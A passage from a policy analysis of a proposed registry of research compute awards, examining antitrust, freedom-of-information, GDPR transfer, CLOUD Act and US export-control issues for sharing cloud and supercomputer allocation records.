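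The facts of *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) are close to the example above. Makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. The companies, which supplied about 90 percent of the boxes shipped from plants in the Southeast, had not agreed to stick to any price, but the Supreme Court still found the exchange illegal. A registry that showed Google how much AWS had just given the professor would likewise reveal a recent offer to a named customer.

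The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how it judges exchanges of information. They list prices, capacity and customers among the information that can be commercially sensitive. The table applies the guidelines' main factors to a registry.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | A compute registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Old enough to be useless for current decisions | Current or planned | Current, since many awards last a year or less |
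| Detail | Totals that combine many companies | One company's dealings with one customer | One lab's awards |
| Who sees it | An independent body | Rivals | Depends on the design |
| Market | Many small sellers | A few large ones | A few large cloud companies |

In past cases, the Commission has treated a company's data as historical once it was more than a year old. But the guidelines also suggest that data is usually safe to share once its age is several times the length of a typical contract. AWS research credits can last a year, so by this measure a record might stay sensitive for several years.

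Information that a program has already published for legitimate reasons, such as INCITE's list of awards, is usually not sensitive. Competitors may still breach competition law if they exchange the same information in more detail or more often than the program publishes it.

A request from a public program would not exempt the companies from Article 101. Under the guidelines, the article still applies when a public authority encourages companies to share information or lets them decide how much to share. AWS would be safer under a law that specified exactly what it had to report and to whom. The Commission also presumes that a company uses any sensitive information it receives from a rival, unless the company publicly objects or reports the contact. If a registry operator emailed AWS's records to Google by mistake, Google would therefore have to object publicly or report the email to avoid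 that presumption.

Access to the records is the easiest factor to control. If AWS reports to a public program that keeps the figures from other companies, no rival learns anything. NAIRR would have to be careful because its matching committee includes representatives of its corporate partners. If the committee discussed a lab's other compute, Microsoft could learn about the lab's AWS credits. Program staff would have to check the registry separately and keep the results from the committee's corporate members.

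Heim and colleagues acknowledge that regulators are already examining competition in large-scale computing. They expect customer oversight to have little effect on competition because their proposal would cover only customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That reasoning doesn't apply to a research registry, which would cover far smaller awards.

### What US agencies have said since 2024

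American companies have little official guidance on these questions. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Those guidelines included a safe harbor for collaborations with no more than 20 percent of a market, which ICLE, a law and economics research group, wants the agencies to restore. The safe harbor would not help the largest cloud companies, because by most estimates AWS, Microsoft and Google together took roughly 60 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025.

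In January 2025 the agencies issued guidelines on competition for workers, warning that companies can break the law by sharing pay data, even through a third party. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing the general guidelines. The FTC named information and data sharing as a possible topic and set an April deadline for comments. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No replacement appears to have come out by early December. A December Justice Department memo on companies' use of AI concentrates on criminal misconduct and internal controls, according to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026).

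AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for safety cooperation, but several wanted guidance or a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. A registry is a far more modest project than a joint slowdown, so a letter is a realistic goal.

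In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh public safety against the loss of competition. Supporters of a registry built for safety would therefore be unwise to argue that safer AI justifies less generous credits. They would need to show that the registry doesn't make credits less generous.

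### The Spanish register of bank borrowers

The most useful European precedent is *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), decided by the European Court of Justice. Spanish lenders wanted a shared register of borrowers' debts and payment histories so they could check applicants before lending. Spain's competition tribunal approved the register in 1999 for five years, on the condition that the operator admit any lender for a fee and hide which lender had made each loan. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, got a lower court to overturn the approval, and Spain's Supreme Court then asked the European Court how to interpret the law.

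The Court held that such a register does not have the aim of restricting competition. It helps lenders judge who will repay, which can make credit cheaper for reliable borrowers, and it helps new lenders enter the market. The Court added that the register would not normally have the effect of restricting competition either, as long as it met three conditions.

| Condition | The Spanish register | A compute registry open to cloud companies |
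|---|---|---|
| The market is not highly concentrated | The Spanish court assumed many competing lenders | Probably fails, because a few companies dominate |
| Users can't identify the lender | The operator hid lenders' names | Possible, but users may guess the provider |
| Access is open on equal terms | Any lender could join for a fee | Possible, if small cloud companies can join |

Market concentration is the hardest problem because no registry design can change it. In 1998 the same Court upheld a ban on an exchange that showed tractor makers in Britain one another's sales in a concentrated market. Failing a condition would not automatically make a compute registry illegal. A court would examine its likely effects, and even a restrictive registry could qualify for an exemption if it brought benefits that customers shared, went no further than necessary and left enough competition. Houwen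 (2008) concluded from the case that companies in any doubt need a rigorous study of their market before they share anything.

Equal access matters because a database can also harm the companies it leaves out. The European Commission investigated Insurance Ireland, a trade association, over access to a claims database whose users held 98 percent of the market. A new cloud company could raise a similar objection if AWS and Google could see which labs had run out of credits and it could not.

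The comparison with lending is also imperfect, because a bank needs to know about an applicant's other debts to judge whether it will be repaid, while a cloud company that gives a student $5,000 has no similar need to know what she received elsewhere. Public programs have a reason to ask because they are rationing scarce machines or looking for risky projects. The case for letting cloud companies search the registry is therefore weak, and excluding them would remove most of the competition problem.

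Spain also had a public register that suits this purpose better than the private one. Its central bank already collected similar information from lenders, but only for loans above a minimum size. A public body could likewise collect records of only the large computing awards from competing cloud companies.

### Legal protection for banks and cybersecurity teams

Congress has twice encouraged private companies to share sensitive information by protecting them from liability. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 covers financial institutions, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers companies in any industry.

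| | Section 314(b) | The 2015 act |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may share | Information about suspected money laundering or terrorism | Technical signs of cyberattacks, and defenses against them |
| Who may take part | Financial institutions that register with the Treasury, and their associations | Private companies and public bodies |
| Protection | From liability under federal and state law and under contracts | From liability, with an explicit antitrust exemption |
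| Expiry | None | December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it |

Neither law would cover a compute registry, because cloud companies are not financial institutions and a lab's GPU-hours are not a sign of a cyberattack. The 2015 act also expressly withholds permission to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or competitive plans, which are close to what cloud companies would share.

Section 314(b) is the better model because it concerns customers and protects a bank that breaks a promise of confidentiality. In 2020 the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, confirmed that a non-bank company can run a sharing service for banks, much as a neutral operator would run a registry. However, banks use Section 314(b) when they already suspect someone. A registry would have to count ordinary labs' computing to find the few that need a closer look, and Congress might be less willing to protect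 that kind of sharing. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed platform for cloud companies would face the same difficulty if it tracked every customer.

The evidence that legal protection leads to more sharing is mixed. Registration under Section 314(b) is voluntary, and many eligible institutions have not signed up, although FinCEN has repeatedly encouraged more to join. Successful investigations show that sharing can help, but they don't show how many cases banks would have missed without it. Under the 2015 act, the Department of Homeland Security set up an automated system for exchanging threat data. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume of shared data fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022 as participants left. That figure excludes sharing through private groups, which may have increased.

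Penalties can change behavior more than protection does. US law required banks to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators didn't enforce it and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. A voluntary registry might similarly attract the cloud companies with the least to lose from joining.

The 2015 act also shows the risk of relying on temporary protection. It briefly expired during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Business groups want a 10-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible,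 insists on adding a provision about speech. A cloud company that gave its records to a registry under a law like this could lose its protection over an unrelated dispute. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the antitrust agencies had earlier said that exchanging technical threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but they have made no such statement about data on customers' computing.

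### Freedom-of-information requests

Once a cloud company gives records to a US federal agency, anyone, including reporters and rivals, can request them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). One of the act's exemptions covers confidential commercial information from outside the government.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much food-stamp money each store had taken in. The Supreme Court let the government withhold the figures because the stores kept them private and the government had promised to do the same. AWS could make a similar argument about figures on its research credits, as long as it keeps them private and the agency promises confidentiality before collecting them. The argument would be weaker for credits that reach a lab through NAIRR, which publishes the winners' names.

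The choice of operator also affects which disclosure rules apply. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA did not cover data from federal grant-funded research that the agency had never obtained. A university could therefore run a registry with an NSF grant and keep most of its records outside FOIA. But a state university has to follow its state's public records law, and the likely hosts in California, Illinois and New York would each be subject to a different one. A private nonprofit would usually be exempt from these state laws. In Europe, EuroHPC JU has to follow EU rules on access to documents, which protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

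Congress could settle the matter for federal agencies with a specific exemption, as it did for threat data in the 2015 act. Export records are another precedent. Exporters file shipment details electronically, and Avellar and Grunewald note that several agencies can read the filings, which are withheld from the public for commercial and national-security reasons.

### Safeguards for a registry with cloud companies

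The European guidelines recommend a *trustee*, an independent organization that collects information under confidentiality agreements and passes on only combined figures. For a compute registry, this could be a nonprofit that sells no computing. Each cloud company would also need a *clean team*, a few employees who handle the records and have no part in sales. The trustee's independence isn't enough by itself. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a data company that served competing meat processors, alleging that its reports helped the processors restrict competition and that they could identify the companies behind supposedly anonymous figures.

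A lab's total can reveal a provider in the same way, even without any names. Suppose Microsoft already knew about the imaginary lab's five awards from public programs, which come to 660,625 H100-hours, and then learned that the lab's exact total is 661,875. It could subtract to find the other 1,250 hours, which are the student's $5,000 in AWS credits at $4 an hour. A range such as "500,000 to 1 million hours" would hide those credits. A yes-or-no answer on whether the lab has passed a safety trigger would reveal even less, and if an agency received only that answer, a FOIA request could produce little more.

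Delays are harder to use, because a record old enough to be harmless to competition is too old for a reviewer. The registry could give authorized reviewers current answers and delay only the statistics visible to companies. For those statistics, it could borrow a rule that the US agencies once applied to surveys of health-care prices but have since withdrawn. The rule required the data to be more than three months old and to come from at least five providers, with none supplying over a quarter of any figure. AWS alone might supply more than a quarter of the cloud credits, so the registry might have to combine the credits with public computing time or publish nothing.

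The 5,000 GPU-hour cutoff suggested earlier for safety vetting would also protect cloud companies' customer lists. At $4 an hour, the cutoff equals $20,000 in credits, so AWS would report few of its academic customers, and a leak would reveal far fewer names to its rivals.

The operator could describe these rules to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter before collecting any records. A favorable letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses, so cloud companies would probably want the same rules written into their contracts with the operator.

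## Sharing records across borders

A research collaboration can legally hold computing time under several governments at once. INCITE accepts proposals from researchers and organizations anywhere in the world. EuroHPC JU requires the applicant to work in an eligible country, but collaborators elsewhere can still benefit from the award. Cineca's *EuroHPC Projects* says that individual centers may add their own restrictions, so eligibility can differ even between two machines in one program. British labs can apply for time on EuroHPC JU supercomputers paid for by Horizon 2020, an earlier EU research program, so one lab could have time on an EU machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, Aurora in Illinois and AWS in the same year.

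Researchers can hold large compute allocations abroad. Suppose one of the five researchers on the imaginary lab's INCITE project works in Paris. A registry of European awards would not include her planned share of Aurora, which is 600,000 H100-hours, nearly four times the whole EuroHPC award in the example.

### One query from San Diego to Finland

Suppose the NAIRR operations center in San Diego wants to know how much European computing the professor uses. EuroHPC JU's public list has the award under her colleague's name, so San Diego queries LUMI, whose member list and usage logs would show her:

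1. San Diego sends the professor's ORCID iD and the reason for asking. No general US law prevents this, since the main federal limits on sending personal data abroad cover bulk transfers to China, Russia and a few other countries. The university does have to keep any promises NAIRR made to applicants.
2. LUMI's staff search their records. GDPR now protects the professor, although she is American, because LUMI's partners are in Europe. They need a legal basis for the search, just as they would for a query from another European center.
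3. LUMI sends its answer to California. This is an international transfer, which GDPR allows only by certain routes. A bare "yes, she is above the limit" counts too, because it concerns an identifiable person.
4. San Diego uses the answer, and NSF may ask for a copy. The terms of the transfer will normally restrict passing it on.

The third step is the hardest. The answer would also describe the Finnish colleague's project, and she never applied to NAIRR.

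The easiest route for a transfer is an *adequacy decision*, which Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* defines as a finding that a country, sector or organization protects personal data about as well as the EU does. The European Commission adopted one for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework on July 10, 2023 (Bossi Malafosse, *Appeal seeking annulment of the Data Privacy Framework dismissed*). That decision doesn't cover the whole United States. Bloomberg Law's *How EU–US Data Privacy Plan Might Fare in CJEU Appeal* (2025) describes the framework as a self-certification system for companies, and an organization can join only if the FTC or the Department of Transportation has authority over it.

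| Recipient in the United States | Can it join the framework? | Most likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Google or Microsoft | Yes | Standard contract |
| University of California, for the San Diego center | No | Standard contract or agreement between public bodies |
| Private nonprofit | Usually not | Standard contract |
| NSF or the Department of Energy | No | Agreement between public bodies |

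Under the transfer rules alone, LUMI could therefore send the professor's record to Amazon more easily than to NAIRR. A registry needs transfers to public programs to be easier than transfers to cloud providers, because public programs have a better reason to request the records.

The framework may not last, either. The Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, over US surveillance practices, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). A lower EU court upheld the current one in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who had challenged it, appealed the next month. Captain Compliance's *Latombe Pleas in EU-US Data Privacy Framework Appeal Published* reports that the EU has since published his arguments. The Court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December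 2026. Nash's *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* (2025) calls the framework vulnerable to political change in Washington. The Commission can also suspend or narrow its decision on the framework without waiting for the Court, according to IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*.

If the framework were struck down, even a registry that never relied on it could have trouble transferring records. Anyone using the Commission's *standard contractual clauses*, a ready-made contract for transfers, has to consider whether the recipient's national law would undermine the contract. A ruling that US surveillance law is inadequate would make it much harder to argue that US law doesn't undermine a contract with a recipient in San Diego.

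The clauses also require the recipient to accept supervision by a European regulator and to let the people concerned sue in a European court. A state university may be unable to agree to that, and federal agencies generally don't. GDPR also lets public bodies sign a binding agreement with each other or a less formal arrangement approved by a data protection authority. This option suits NSF and the Department of Energy best. The professor and her colleague could instead give explicit consent, but regulators treat this as an exception for occasional transfers, so it wouldn't support routine queries.

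If EuroHPC JU answered the request instead of LUMI, Regulation 2018/1725 would apply. Its routes for transferring data abroad are similar, but an EU body can rely on an adequacy decision only for transfers that serve its own tasks. As with the public-task basis inside Europe, a search for duplicate awards would meet that test more easily than safety vetting.

Sharing records between the EU and the UK is easier. The Commission's adequacy decision for the UK, renewed in December 2025, covers universities and public bodies as well as companies, and the UK recognizes the EU's protections in return. Bristol and LUMI could therefore exchange records without a special contract, though each would still need a legal basis. Sending Bristol's records to San Diego would face the same obstacle as sending LUMI's, because the UK's arrangement with the United States is an extension of the Data Privacy Framework.

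A registry could avoid some transfers. The professor has a right to a copy of her own data from LUMI, and European regulators don't apply the transfer rules when a person hands over her own information. She could attach the copy to her NAIRR application, but researchers who submit their own records can also leave them out. GDPR doesn't cover anonymous statistics, such as hours by country and field, so a registry could send them across the Atlantic freely.

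### When a government demands the records

Governments can also obtain records without the registry's cooperation. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a valid warrant, court order or subpoena can make a cloud or communications company under US jurisdiction hand over customer data it controls, even from a server in Europe. The law covers account records as well as the contents of files. In November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against foreign concerns about the act, according to TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out* (2026).

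A registry would change little for records of the student's AWS credits, because investigators can already ask Amazon for them. But if LUMI's partners keep its logs on their own systems in Europe, an American court would have difficulty obtaining them. If the logs were copied to a registry hosted on Microsoft Azure, the court could obtain them through Microsoft, even if the servers were in Helsinki.

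Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to take measures against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with EU or national law. A company can obey a foreign order based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, it can comply only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, including court review of the company's objections. The GDPR separately restricts foreign orders for personal data.

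A registry would hold both personal and non-personal data. A professor's name and compute hours fall under GDPR, while a university's total or a machine log without user details may fall under the Data Act. A cloud company hosting the registry could receive an order that is valid in the United States but unlawful to obey in Europe. The registry's builder could reduce this risk by choosing a European operator with no American parent or branch, or by encrypting the records with keys that only the supercomputing centers hold, so that the host could hand over only encrypted data.

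### What the United States asks of clouds with foreign customers

To monitor foreigners who use its chips remotely, the United States also proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers and keep records on them. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* adds that providers would have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The repeal of the 2023 executive order removed part of the proposal's legal basis, but a 2021 order about foreign hackers also supports the customer checks, so Commerce could revive them.

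Congress has considered a broader power. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control access through the cloud much as it controls shipments. Existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, doesn't explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House passed its version of the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In July, Avellar and Grunewald still described the bill as under consideration, and the Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it since.

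The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without waiting for the bill. It had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since November 19 and narrows that exemption. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centers and chip exporters must also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

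According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a score based on a chip's speed and the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, ten times as many as the imaginary lab's awards would keep running all year.

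BIS counts capacity at one data center or across "linked" ones, which are networked to work as a unified whole. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, for 2,100 in total, without putting any provider over the threshold. A shared registry would close this gap in the rule.

| US measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the government would learn | Total across providers? |
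|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-verification proposal of 2024 | Not final | Each provider's large foreign training runs | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House only | Depends on rules that Commerce would write | Not by itself |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Misuse that a provider suspects and chooses to report | No |
| BIS chip rule | In force; comments open until January 19, 2027 | Details in license applications and some export reports | Only for linked data centers |

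IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes reporting under the Cloud Security Act as voluntary. Such reports might show that two companies have the same suspicious customer, but only if both noticed something wrong.

The BIS rule could still make a registry easier to build, because providers will have to collect better information on their customers' owners. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that one cloud company has tightened its checks on all customers and blocked internet traffic from the listed countries. Blocking traffic is a weak check on its own, because an internet address shows roughly where a connection comes from but not who owns the company using it. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a data center company that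 has an office in Singapore and is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

### Visibility for one government, exposure for another

Governments have a reasonable case for wanting to see foreign users' total compute allocations. BIS warns that advanced computing can support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A reviewer who sees only domestic awards can miss a group that has spread its work across several countries. A country that exports chips or gives away time on its own machines may also feel entitled to know what other compute the recipient has.

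Countries asked for records have good reasons to hesitate. Another government could use the Finnish colleague's entry to plan a competing program, recruit her students or decide on a visa. American law might also prevent San Diego from keeping a promise to Finland. The 2025 order on information silos, which pushes agencies to share unclassified records, would do little to reassure the Finns. American officials could in turn object to showing details of Department of Energy projects to EuroHPC JU and dozens of European governments.

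These worries are manageable if the aim is to avoid duplicate awards, because both sides save computing time and each can limit its answers to titles and dates. The exchange is less equal when the aim is national security, because each government wants to learn about the other's users while keeping its own sensitive projects out. The registry would then lack the records that matter most for security. If NAIRR suddenly asked five European centers about one professor, their staff might also guess from the query that she was under investigation. GDPR doesn't cover EU countries' own national security work, so their intelligence services could handle such a case separately, but LUMI can't use that exemption for ordinary research administration.

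### One country, the EU, or both sides of the Atlantic

The table compares how much each scope would cover if every program and cloud company in it took part. The Paris lab has the 600,000-hour share of Aurora and a EuroHPC award of 160,000 H100-hours.

| Scope | Agreement needed | Imaginary American lab | Paris lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | Contracts among programs, plus consent from cloud customers | 94% | 79% |
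| EU only | Agreement among EuroHPC JU, the countries and the centers, ideally backed by an EU law | 6% | 21% |
| EU and United States | Both of the above, plus a binding agreement on transfers | 100% | 100% |

An American registry would capture most of both labs' compute, because Aurora accounts for most of their totals, but it would miss most of the compute used by a European group that worked mainly on national machines. A purely European registry would miss most of the Paris lab's compute. The registry's staff could recover much of this from INCITE's public list, which names co-investigators but doesn't give each one's share. None of the three scopes would cover machines in Britain, Canada or Asia. They would also miss compute that a lab buys or owns, unless the registry collected those records separately.

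Cloud credits are hard to assign to a single country. AWS's European customers normally have contracts with an Amazon company in Luxembourg, so an American registry's request for their records would be subject to the same transfer rules as a query to LUMI. Without those records, however, the registry would miss European labs that depend on American clouds.

Adding the UK to a European registry would be the easiest international step, since adequacy decisions already cover the public bodies involved. An agreement with the United States would take much longer. After the Court of Justice struck down the previous data-transfer framework in July 2020, the two sides took three years to replace it, even with transatlantic commerce as an incentive.

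EU countries already have experience with a similar exchange. Under agreements linked to a US tax law of 2010, banks in most EU countries report their American customers' accounts to the local tax authority, which forwards the information to the United States. EuroHPC JU could likewise collect records from its centers and forward those of projects with American members. But the tax reports go out once a year, which is too slow for a six-month computing award. Belgium's data protection authority also ruled in 2025 that the country's transfers violated GDPR, even though they were made under a treaty.

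No international AI agreement made public in 2026 appears to provide for exchanging records of researchers' computing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that their audits could one day help countries check compliance with such an agreement. They also mention a framework that G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, is developing for Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. The framework is meant to make the uses of advanced computing more transparent, but it is a company's project and gives Finland no treaty basis for answering San Diego's query.
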